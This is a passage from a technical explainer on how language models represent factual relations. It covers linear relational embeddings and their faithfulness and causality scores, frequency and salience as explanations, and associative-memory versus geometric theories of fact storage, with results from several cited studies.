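Two adjustments make this work in a real model. The first is to leave out the factor $1/\beta$, because larger edits succeed more often. The second is to invert $W$ only along its strongest directions, because an exact inverse would amplify the many directions to which $W$ barely responds until they dominated the result. Hernandez and colleagues use the 198 strongest directions for "plays the instrument".

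Adding $\Delta s$ to GPT-J's hidden state at "Davis" changed its completion of "Miles Davis plays the" from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band". A similar edit changed the creator of Siri from Apple to Google, and the model went on to write about Siri's success within Google Maps. The causality score is the share of such edits after which the intended object is the model's top prediction.

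The LRE edit seems to do more than write the word "guitar" into the hidden state. Inserting either the output vector $o'$ or the unembedding vector for "guitar" at the name had different effects from the LRE edit. Replacing Davis's representation with Stevens's, which gives the best possible result for an edit of this kind, had effects much like those of the LRE edit across layers.

### Which relations pass

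The data set contains 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Besides facts about people, companies and places, it covers common sense (the colour of a fruit), grammar (the past tense of a verb) and stereotypes (the gender people associate with an occupation). In 48% of the relations, the LRE matched the model for a clear majority of subjects. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Different objects in the data | Faithfulness | Causality score |
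|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport of a professional athlete | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The two scores are correlated across relations (0.84), but the causality score is nearly always higher. For currencies, the LRE predicts the model's answer only 58% of the time, yet edits computed from it succeed 98% of the time. An edit only has to push the hidden state far enough towards the new object, so it can succeed even when the matrix is rough. Edits with ROME raised the same problem, since they worked even in layers where causal tracing hadn't located the fact.

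Simpler maps did worse in all four categories of relation. One only added a constant vector to the subject representation, as in the Madrid and Paris analogy. Another applied an LRE to the embedding of the subject's name, before any layer had processed it. Its weaker results suggest that the LRE's matrix depends on the attributes that enrichment adds. A third decoded the subject representation directly with the unembedding matrix.

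Hernandez and colleagues also fitted a matrix by linear regression to the same eight subject and object pairs. Eight pairs constrain a matrix along only eight directions, whereas each Jacobian describes how the model responds to a change in any direction, so regression was at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues later used regression with three quarters of the facts in each relation and a penalty on large matrix entries. They scored each map by how much closer it brought the remaining subject representations to the direction of the right objects. Across 28 relations and four models, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90. The ranking of relations therefore doesn't depend much on whether the matrix comes from Jacobians or from regression.

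The company-CEO relation failed with every method. GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, but no linear map agreed with it more than 6% of the time. Reading the company's representation from other layers or drawing different examples didn't help. The model must get from these companies to their CEOs in some way that one matrix can't approximate. (The relations that fail worst tend to have names of people or companies as objects.)

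For relations that pass, the choice of layer matters. On the sport relation, the LRE worked well when the researchers read the subject representation at any layer from 7 to 17, but faithfulness collapsed after that. They suspect that later layers at the athlete's name replace his attributes with information about the next word, "plays". When they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

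The wording of the prompt mattered much less. Results for four phrasings of the capital question ranged from 84% to 87%. LREs computed from prompts with example facts also did about as well on subject representations from prompts containing only the subject's name.

Results are also uneven in a newer model. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted LREs to OLMo-3-7B, whose training data are public. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. The capital figure is probably a little too high, because the data set has only 24 countries for that relation and the researchers picked the layer and $\beta$ that worked best on the subjects they then scored. But this bias is too small to explain the 80-point gap, and it also applies to the father relation.

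Both studies compare only the first token of each answer, so an LRE and the model can agree in ways that mean very little. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so an LRE can score well on that relation without identifying a single university. Faithfulness was at first 100% for two other relations, the years in which presidents were born and elected. Rohweder and colleagues found that the model's tokenizer puts a separate space before a number, and that the LRE and the model had agreed only on the space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%.

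### The anchor and the subject term

An LRE's output is the sum of two vectors. One is the constant $b$, called the anchor, which is the same for every subject. The other is $\beta Ws$, called the subject term. In the invented example, the anchor favoured "trumpet" and the subject term shifted the output for Hendrix to "guitar".

Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves only the anchor. On GPT-J, the anchor alone still agreed with the model 17% of the time on average across relations, because some answers are common. This agreement rate is a useful baseline for any faithfulness score.

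Rohweder and colleagues use a slightly different constant, so that $\beta$ amplifies only what distinguishes a subject from the reference subjects $s_i$:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(s - s_i)$$

At $\beta = 1$ this equals the original formula. They report that the shared part then dominates and the LRE returns much the same object for every subject, which also shows why $\beta$ has to be larger. Their anchor is again everything that doesn't depend on $s$.

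They then tested whether the anchor or the subject term carries the relation. They took two relations that apply to the same subjects and added the subject term of one to the anchor of the other. For 22 countries, the relations were "capital" and "largest city". In each country these are different cities, and OLMo-3-7B gives both correctly. For Australia, combining the anchor for "capital" with the subject term for "largest city" could produce Canberra or Sydney. For 24 athletes, the relations were "sport" and "position in that sport".

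They also tried a neutral subject term, computed from "Australia is known for" and equivalent prompts, which mention none of the four relations. The table shows how many subjects got the right object for the anchor's relation.

| Anchor | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | With the neutral subject term | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
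| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The anchor for "capital" produced 12 capitals with either subject term and none alone, so the subject term must contribute something about the country, but that contribution doesn't have to come from a prompt about capitals. When the researchers used the neutral term of the wrong subject, the anchors got 0 countries, 6 positions and 3 sports right. In this experiment, the anchor determined which relation the LRE applied, and the subject term determined its subject.

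The two relations in each pair are similar, though. The answer to both "capital" and "largest city" is a prominent city in the country, so a subject term that raises the scores of all the country's prominent cities would work for either. When the subject term came from a prompt about currencies, the number of correct capitals fell from 12 to 6 and the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 5, so the subject term isn't fully interchangeable between relations. "Father" and "mother" would have made a stricter test, because the answer to both is a person's name, but their LREs almost never produce the right object.

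The LRE for capitals also reproduced only 12 of the 22 answers that the model gets right. Some of its errors were the country's own name, as for Kazakhstan, or a famous city associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco. Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta = 3$ after looking at an earlier version of the experiment that used many of the same subjects. However, the swap barely depended on the choice of reference subjects. Across 500 reference subjects drawn from other countries and athletes, using the foreign subject term gave on average one or two fewer correct answers than using the original. Results with the neutral term varied more, from 7 to 20 correct positions.

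Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda drew a similar division between relation heads and subject heads. In both accounts, the answer is the sum of one part for the relation and another for the subject, but nobody has shown that relation heads produce the anchor.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for relations between forms of a word, multiplying by the average Jacobian without adding the bias term works nearly as well as the full LRE in GPT-J and Llama-7b. The matrix must therefore encode most of the relation in these cases.

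### Does the model compute the map?

The matrix $W$ summarizes the combined effect of many attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-J, and no single component contains it. Together, these components can produce nearly linear behaviour without any of them being linear. A linear function would change by exactly as much as its Jacobian predicts, so the need for $\beta$ shows that the computation is not linear between subjects. For certain relations, the LRE therefore describes well which object the model ranks first, but it describes the size of the model's response less well.

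The edits are the strongest evidence that the description captures something the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues computed $W$ from the model's own derivatives, without training it on the answers. Inverting $W$ yields changes to the subject representation that have the intended effect on the rest of the model.

Another of their experiments shows that an LRE can give the true answer when the model doesn't. They stated a falsehood twice in a prompt, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then let GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's LRE to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the top token was the true answer 54% of the time. The subject representation often still held the true answer, but the rest of the prompt overrode it. So the LRE describes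 one route from subject to answer, and the model's output also depends on others.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if one model has a given linear relation, so does every model with the same next-token probabilities. Models with the same probabilities can have quite different hidden states, so linearity could otherwise be an accident of how one particular model arranges its vectors.

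They define linearity using final-layer hidden states. Let $f(s)$ be the one at the end of a text $s$, such as "Miles Davis", and $f(sq)$ the one after adding a query $q$, such as "plays the". The relation is linear if there is a matrix $A$ and a vector $a$ such that, for every text $s$,

$$f(sq) = A f(s) + a$$

The full definition requires this only for the directions that matter to the possible answers. The simplest case of the proof is short. Suppose a second model has the same probabilities and hidden states $\tilde f$ of the same length. Earlier work had shown that the two sets of hidden states then differ only by an invertible matrix $M$, so that $f = M\tilde f$, provided that the model's vectors use all the available dimensions. Substituting this into the equation above and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives

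$$\tilde f(sq) = (M^{-1}AM)\,\tilde f(s) + M^{-1}a$$

The second model has a different matrix and constant, but the relation is still linear. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models whose hidden states have different lengths or don't use all dimensions. In those cases, the linear relation must involve only the parts of the hidden states that affect the next-token probabilities, and the other parts can differ arbitrarily between the models.

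The theorem means that this kind of linearity depends on the model's probabilities and not on how it stores them, so it can't reveal the mechanism. Two models could compute the same probabilities by entirely different steps and both have this linearity. The theorem also requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have, and it concerns the final layer, whereas LREs start from earlier ones. The evidence for earlier layers is empirical. Hernandez and colleagues found that the relations with high faithfulness in GPT-J also tended to have it in GPT-2 XL (rank correlation 0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71).

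Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a version of this definition without using Jacobians. They run the model twice, once on a sentence alone and once on the sentence with a question about it. From the hidden state $f(s)$ of the first run, a linear classifier has to predict the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers in the second:

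$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,w_y \cdot f(s) + b_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,w_{y'} \cdot f(s) + b_{y'}}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_y$ and $b_y$ to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The method needs no list of correct objects because the model's own answers are the target. This objective is also stricter than faithfulness because it compares whole distributions, not just top answers.

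The questions were about which of 20 languages a sentence is in, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's agreement with the model's top answers at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.88 for fact or opinion and 0.94 for truth. A classifier trained on shuffled hidden states scored between 0.05 and 0.49. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, reached only 0.62 for language.

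LREs came close to these results only on truth. They were also very sensitive to $\beta$, whose best value ranged from 0.5 to 5 depending on the model and the question. Valer and colleagues conclude that LREs miss some linear relations, so an answer may be linearly available in the hidden state even when the faithfulness score is low.

The comparison favours the classifier, however, because it trained on thousands of sentences per question, while each LRE came from five examples and needed a different prompt format. More importantly, the classifier is a probe, so it may rely on information that the model never uses. The four questions also have at most 20 possible answers and concern whole sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained classifier would recover the chief executives that the LREs failed to recover.

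## Why are some relations linear and others not?

LREs reproduce most of OLMo-3-7B's answers about capitals but very few of its answers about fathers. Researchers have proposed three explanations for such gaps. Training data may mention some subjects and objects together much more often than others. Some objects may be salient, meaning they are among the first things the model associates with the subject. Or a relation may have so few possible objects that even a crude map often picks the right one, in which case a high score is weak evidence of linearity.

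### Frequency in the training data

Lee and colleagues list only one empirical study of when linear representations form, by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who fitted LREs for 25 factual relations to GPT-J and to the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names and counted how often each subject occurred with its object in the same training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text that the model processes at once. They preferred the causality score to faithfulness because an LRE can easily match a model that gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

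A relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects occurred together. The correlation was 0.66 for how often the subjects occurred and 0.59 for the objects, so it seems to matter that the two names occur together. The average causality score exceeded 90% above 1,097 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this, and GPT-J also had different training data.

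The thresholds did not depend on the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues tested eight intermediate versions of OLMo models, the earliest saved after 41 billion training tokens, about 2% of the total. Relations that had passed the threshold by then had high causality scores, so linear structure can appear early in training. But frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, and the study did not test this by training models on the same relation at different frequencies.

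A model can recall facts accurately without representing the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, but edits computed from the LRE succeeded only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training data. Linear structure can also be present when accuracy is low. At one point in training, edits for the relation between foods and their countries of origin succeeded 65% of the time, while the model's accuracy was 42%.

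If frequency produces linearity, we should be able to estimate frequency from linearity. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo's LRE scores and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object occurs in GPT-J's training data were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression on answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. However, LRE scores were hardly better than simple baselines at predicting how often a subject and object occur together, the quantity that correlated best with linearity.

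*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect linearity to be linked to frequency. Cross-entropy is the standard training penalty, which is large when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The paper shows that when a hidden state has too few dimensions to keep everything, this penalty favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, the product of frequency and usefulness determines what the model keeps, so frequency alone would not be enough. The general version of the theory concerns groups of directions rather than individual named features, so it doesn't directly predict which relations will be linear.

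### What the model is ready to say about a subject

Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict an LRE's faithfulness without using the relation. Their entity lens estimates what a model is ready to say after "X is known for", where X is the subject. For Australia, it works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state $s$ at "Australia" from layer 17, about halfway through OLMo-3-7B.
2. Choose eight other countries as references. For each one, compute the Jacobian $J_i$ from its hidden state $s_i$ to the final hidden state on the prompt "X is known for".
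3. Subtract each reference country's hidden state from Australia's, multiply the difference by that country's Jacobian, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

4. Multiply by the unembedding matrix to rank every token in the vocabulary.
5. Ask the model for Australia's capital in a separate prompt, and look up the rank of its answer in the list.

The relation enters only in the last step, where its score depends on the median rank of the model's answers over all the relation's subjects. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out any one type of subject, such as people or countries. Controlling for how common the answer tokens are in general didn't weaken it.

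The subtraction in step 3 removes what the subject shares with the references. For Russia, it is meant to demote "Europe" and promote "vodka" and "Kremlin". But it can also remove the answer when the references share it. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 with eight non-French people as references and 665 with eight French people. Without the subtraction, the rank was between 55 and 82 for every set of references tested. This simpler version predicted faithfulness about equally well (0.77), and it also supplied the neutral subject term in the anchor experiment.

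The lens did less well in the six other models. The correlations were 0.43 for GPT-J, 0.50 for Pythia 6.9B, 0.55 for Qwen3.8 27B, 0.66 for both Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B Base, and 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. The correlations also depended on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B Base, the original wording gave only 0.34. After seeing this poor result, Rohweder and colleagues noticed unusually large hidden states at the first position in the text, so they put a line break before the subject, which raised the correlation to 0.66. In the same model, applying the unembedding matrix directly to the subject representation predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79).

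Some of the agreement could come from the method, because the lens and the LRE both multiply subject representations by averaged Jacobians. Rohweder and colleagues therefore also measured salience from ordinary text. They had the model continue "X is best known for" and "Here are some facts about X. First," for 90 tokens each, and checked whether the right object appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities, the sport for 69% of athletes, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for 11% of people. Across the 14 relations measured, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the right object in its top five. They also have a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the faithfulness scores in the paper, which supports the salience explanation without relying on the lens.

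### Can frequency and salience be separated?

Rohweder and colleagues also tested frequency and found weaker correlations than Merullo and colleagues had. Faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with how often the subject and object occur together, at 0.57 with the object's frequency, and at only 0.14 with the subject's frequency.

The two studies measured different things, so the 0.46 doesn't contradict the earlier 0.82. Rohweder and colleagues counted documents that contain both names, however far apart, while Merullo and colleagues counted shared training sequences for the OLMo models. One study used rank correlation and the other Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The studies also used different models and sets of relations.

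Most importantly, one study predicted faithfulness and the other predicted the causality score, and these can rank relations differently. In the fully trained OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues tested, the causality score, which measures how often edits work, was higher for the CEOs of companies than for the constellations of stars. In OLMo-3-7B, however, faithfulness is 5% for CEOs and 47% for constellations.

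Neither set of correlations shows whether salience matters separately from frequency. A capital may be salient because text often mentions it together with its country. To separate the two, researchers would have to check whether the lens still predicts faithfulness among relations with similar co-occurrence counts, but Rohweder and colleagues report the correlations only one at a time.

The anchor experiment suggests that frequency may matter even within a single relation. Of its 22 countries, nine came from the original data set and 13 were added and appear less often in text. The LRE reproduced the capitals of seven of the nine but only five of the 13. The results for largest cities were the same. Rarity is a plausible cause because the relation and the kind of answer are held constant. However, the numbers are small, and the lesser-known countries' capitals may also be less salient.

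### How many answers are possible?

Hernandez and colleagues found that LREs fail for company CEOs and suggested that the size of the answer space might explain why. They argued that a model may be unable to encode so many names of people and companies linearly at a single layer, and may have to use several layers instead.

At the other extreme, a map can score well because most of a relation's answers are the same. In the data set's relation between landmarks and continents, about 74% of the answers are "Antarctica". An LRE that returned "Antarctica" for every landmark would therefore look quite faithful to a model that knows the facts. Merullo and colleagues dropped this relation for that reason.

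The table compares eight relations in OLMo-3-7B, using figures from Rohweder and colleagues. A low rank in the third column means the answer is salient.

| Relation | Subjects per object | Median rank of the model's answer in the entity lens | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| Capital of a country | 1.0 | 7 | 88% |
| Sport of a professional athlete | 63.6 | 17 | 95% |
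| Continent of a landmark | 189.4 | 270 | 92% |
| Father of a person | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7% |
| University of a person | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
| Currency of a country | 1.3 | 31,000 | 40% |
| CEO of a company | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

Capitals and fathers both have one subject per object, so near-unique answers alone can't explain why one LRE works and the other doesn't. Salience fits this pair well but not currencies and CEOs, whose ranks are almost the same although their LREs differ by 35 percentage points. The data contain a few dozen currencies but hundreds of CEOs, which fits the answer-space explanation. Countries and their currencies probably also appear together more often than most companies and their CEOs.

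Across all the relations, the number of subjects per object correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36). It correlated more strongly with how far the LRE's faithfulness exceeded the lens's prediction (0.60). Faithfulness was 24 percentage points higher than predicted for the continents of landmarks and 38 points lower for people's fathers. Salience therefore seems to explain faithfulness best in the middle of the range. At the ends, the size of the answer space raises or lowers faithfulness regardless of what the subject representation contains.

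High faithfulness is thus not always evidence of a linear relation. For the gender associated with a first name, it was 53%, but with two main answers a constant guess could do about as well. Valer and colleagues propose a score that detects trivial cases. It uses normalized entropy $H$, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - H(\text{average of the distributions}) + \text{average of } H(\text{each distribution})$$

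The score is 1 if the model is certain of the same answer for every subject, because both entropies are 0, and also if it is always completely undecided, because both entropies are 1. The score is 0 only if the model is certain each time and uses all answers equally often. The score detects extreme cases but can miss milder ones. For example, if a model were always certain and gave one answer for 74% of subjects and another for 26%, the score would be only 0.17, even though always guessing the more common answer would be right for about three quarters of the subjects.

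### What first-token scoring hides

The university relation has a faithfulness of 59% even though its answers are far from salient. This is probably because 54 of the 91 answers begin with "University". First-token scoring would count that word as correct for anyone who studied at a university such as the University of Oxford or the University of Chicago, so a map that returned it for everyone would also score 59%.

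In the data set, 29 of the 69 universities begin with this word. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues calculated the share of objects whose first token also begins another object. This share exceeds 25% in six of the 47 relations. It is highest for mothers (61%) and fathers (58%), because many people have the same first name. Shared first names make these two relations easier, since the LRE doesn't have to get the surname right, but faithfulness is still only 7% for both. First-token scoring can explain why the university relation looks linear, but not why the parent relations look nonlinear.

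These errors also affect the search for explanations. Rohweder and colleagues corrected the inflated scores for two of the 28 relations, those whose objects are years, and then found a correlation of 0.74 between the entity lens and faithfulness. With the uncorrected scores, the correlation would have been 0.42, and salience would have looked like a much weaker explanation.

### Word forms and facts

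Relations between forms of a word are among the most linear. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) compared 40 relations in GloVe and in two neural models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, which represent text but don't generate it. For each relation, they joined the vectors of two related words into one long vector $e$ and looked for a matrix $M$ that makes $Me$ as close to zero as possible for related pairs, while keeping the squared length of $Me$ at 1 or more for unrelated pairs. The error is the average squared length of $Me$ for related pairs.

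| Type of relation | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | a noun and its plural | 0 |
| Derivational | a verb and a noun formed from it | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | a country and its language | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Lexicographic | a whole and its parts | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Much of this contrast follows from how the test works. The researchers calculated the error on the same pairs they used to find the matrix. An inflectional relation has about 100 pairs, and the joined vectors have at least 600 entries. Because the vectors have more dimensions than there are pairs, a matrix that fits the pairs would almost certainly exist even if the words were paired at random, as long as each word had only one partner.

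Relations in which words have several partners can fail for an equally general reason. Suppose the data list India with Hindi, India with English, and Britain with English. Then the joined vectors satisfy

$$(\text{Britain}, \text{Hindi}) = (\text{Britain}, \text{English}) - (\text{India}, \text{English}) + (\text{India}, \text{Hindi})$$

Whatever the word vectors, a matrix that sends the three pairs on the right to zero must also send Britain and Hindi to zero, even though the test counts that pair as unrelated. The errors therefore partly measure how much the answers overlap. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also observe that one-to-one relations fit best.

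Tests on new subjects provide better evidence. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* fitted LREs to GPT-J on the same kinds of relation and tested them on held-out pairs. Faithfulness was 95% for word forms and 61% for the other relations. Without the constant vector, it fell to 90% and 40%. Relations between facts or meanings thus depend more on the constant, which is the same for every subject. In Llama-7b, adding only the constant to the subject representation matched the model's answer for a thing's colour 45% of the time, as one might expect when only a few colours are common.

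Word forms also show that a relation can be linear even when it has many possible answers, since nearly every noun has its own plural. Whether frequency or salience explains their high linearity scores is unknown, because neither study covered them. Merullo and colleagues counted only factual relations, and Rohweder and colleagues excluded relations between words because a prompt such as "bigger is known for" makes no sense.

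## Are facts kept in a lookup table or in the arrangement of the vectors?

Frequency and salience help to predict which relations are linear, but they don't explain how a model stores facts. Theorists have worked out two ways a transformer could do this. In an associative memory, a subject's vector is an arbitrary address, and the weight matrices hold the facts, much like a lookup table. In geometric storage, the subject's vector contains the answers, and the weights only select the one that answers the question. A model could name Miles Davis's instrument either way, but the two designs have to grow differently to store more facts, and they make different mistakes when they run out of space.

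### Facts in the weights

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give every subject $x$ a random vector $e_x$ and every object $y$ a random vector $u_y$, all with $d$ entries and length 1. If $f(x)$ is the object that belongs to $x$, this matrix stores all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

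Multiplying the matrix by a subject's vector retrieves the object:

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'}\cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the correct object's vector. The sum, called cross-talk, adds a small multiple of every other subject's object vector. These multiples are small because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, but their combined effect grows with the number of subjects $N$.

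We can roughly estimate how many facts the matrix can hold. The model scores each object by the dot product of its vector with $We_x$, which gives the right object a score of about 1. Every other subject raises or lowers a score at random by about $1/d$, and together they change it by about $\sqrt{N}/d$ for $N$ facts. With $d = 100$, that is about 0.3 for 1,000 facts and 1 for 10,000 facts, where the cross-talk is as large as the right object's score. The limit is therefore somewhat below $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix.

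Nichani and colleagues prove this result up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the number of facts an MLP layer can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. Researchers had already likened MLP layers to a key-value memory. A one-layer transformer can hold the facts in its attention weights or its MLP weights, as long as one of the two is large enough. In their proofs, they treat the embeddings as fixed because a large network uses them for many purposes, so no single memory can rearrange them.

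Real embeddings cluster more than random vectors do, which makes cross-talk worse. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to any arrangement of subject and object vectors and show how crowding reduces the margin, which is the right object's lead over its closest competitor. They also inserted MLPs that already stored facts into small transformers. Recall became reliable only when the margin was well above zero, because attention passes on a slightly distorted version of the subject's vector. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) had already found a trade-off between the number of facts an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use them.

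If the MLP stores the facts, replacing it should change which facts the model recalls. Garcia and colleagues confirmed this in their small transformers by replacing the whole MLP with one that stored an edited set of facts. The edits succeeded almost perfectly and left other facts unchanged, whereas earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when a tenth of the facts had to change.

### Facts in the vectors

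Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the embeddings carry the facts. Their setting has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Every relation assigns each subject a different object, and all relations draw on the same $N$ objects. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer all $N \times R$ questions with embeddings of size

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

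and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R\log N$. The size of an embedding grows in proportion to the number of relations, but only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With two relations, doubling the number of subjects adds 12 entries, whether it goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

The logarithm comes from the way the proof encodes objects. Each object has a code made of $+1$s and $-1$s. Telling $N$ objects apart takes at least $\log_2 N$ such entries, and the proof uses six times as many so that no two codes are too similar. A subject's embedding is a list of the codes of its $R$ objects, one per relation.

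Take four invented musicians and two relations, "main instrument" and "second instrument". The formula gives $6 \times 2 \times 2 + 1 = 25$ entries. With only four instruments, codes of two entries are enough, which makes the example short enough to work by hand:

| Trumpet | Guitar | Piano | Tuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |

A musician whose main instrument is the trumpet and whose second instrument is the tuba has the embedding $(1, 1, -1, -1, 0)$. The last entry is reserved for the relation's number, so "second instrument" has the embedding $(0, 0, 0, 0, 2)$. Attention adds the two vectors, giving $(1, 1, -1, -1, 2)$.

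The MLP now has to keep the second block and delete the first. For a question about relation $j$, it replaces every entry $v$ in block $\ell$ with

$$[\,v - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+ - [\,-v - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the second block, $j$ and $\ell$ are equal and the formula returns $v$ unchanged. In the first block, it subtracts 2 from numbers that are at most 1, so both terms are zero. Adding the blocks gives $(0, 0) + (-1, -1) = (-1, -1)$, the code for "tuba". Nothing in this MLP concerns the musician. It would work just as well for anyone else whose embedding has the same layout.

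Any system still needs roughly $\log_2 N$ bits per fact, or about 12 bits with 4,096 subjects, and the construction only moves those bits from the MLP to the embedding table. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 entries per subject, so the table holds about 4.7 million numbers for 65,536 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar in both designs. Moving the bits to the table reduces computation, because a model reads only one row of the table for each token but has to multiply by all the weights of an MLP.

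### Which design does training produce?

A proof that an arrangement exists doesn't show that training will find it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. They assigned the objects at random, so a model could not infer any fact from the others.

With learned embeddings, 128 entries were enough to memorize every fact, even with 16 relations, so training found a much more compact arrangement than the one in the proof. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the subject embeddings frozen at their random starting values, which forced the model to store the facts in its other weights. With 16 relations, it needed 512 entries. An MLP in these models has $8d^2$ weights, so it grew from about 131,000 weights to 2.1 million.

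In a further test with eight relations, they varied the number of subjects, $N$, from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest embedding size, $d$, that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, the required size grew with the logarithm of $N$, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to $N$ when the MLP had a fixed width, and to about $\sqrt{N}$ when the MLP's width grew with $d$. The number of MLP weights is proportional to $d$ in the fixed-width case and to $d^2$ in the other, so in both cases it rose in proportion to the number of facts, as expected of an associative memory.

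Three other experiments examined where the trained models keep the facts.

For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear readout, a matrix that maps subject embeddings to object vectors, and tested it on subjects left out of the fit. When the embeddings were learned and large enough, it was right nearly every time. The facts were random, so the matrix could not have inferred a new subject's object from the subjects used in the fit, and the object had to be in the new subject's own embedding. With frozen embeddings, accuracy was at chance.

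**Attribute swaps.** The researchers used the readout matrix in reverse, much as Hernandez and colleagues inverted an LRE, to find the smallest change to a subject's vector that replaces one object with another. After the edit, the model generally gave the new object when asked about that relation and kept its answers about the other relations. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they tried several versions of each edit and reported the best.

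In the most direct test of what the MLP does, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, replaced all its facts with new random ones, and used the readout matrices to calculate subject embeddings that would contain the new objects. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without retraining, whereas an MLP that had memorized the old subject-object pairs should have done no better than chance. The same procedure failed in models trained with frozen embeddings.

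Garcia and colleagues changed the facts by replacing the MLP, but here they changed without any change to the MLP. A transformer can evidently store facts in either the MLP or the embeddings. When training could adjust both, the facts ended up in the embeddings, and the reason is not obvious.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies this puzzle with a graph, a set of points joined by links. The graph consists of many separate paths that start from one central point. Transformers trained only on pairs of neighbouring points still learned similar embeddings for the two ends of a path, although those two points never appeared together in training.

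A lookup table would have fitted the same data. On small graphs, training found one within two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The lookup table also takes up at most about twice as much space, and sometimes no more at all. Neither speed nor compactness therefore explains why the geometric arrangement wins. ("Geometric" has a slightly different meaning in this work. Closeness between vectors reflects closeness in the graph, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues' subject vectors contain the answers themselves.)

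### What happens when the vectors are too small?

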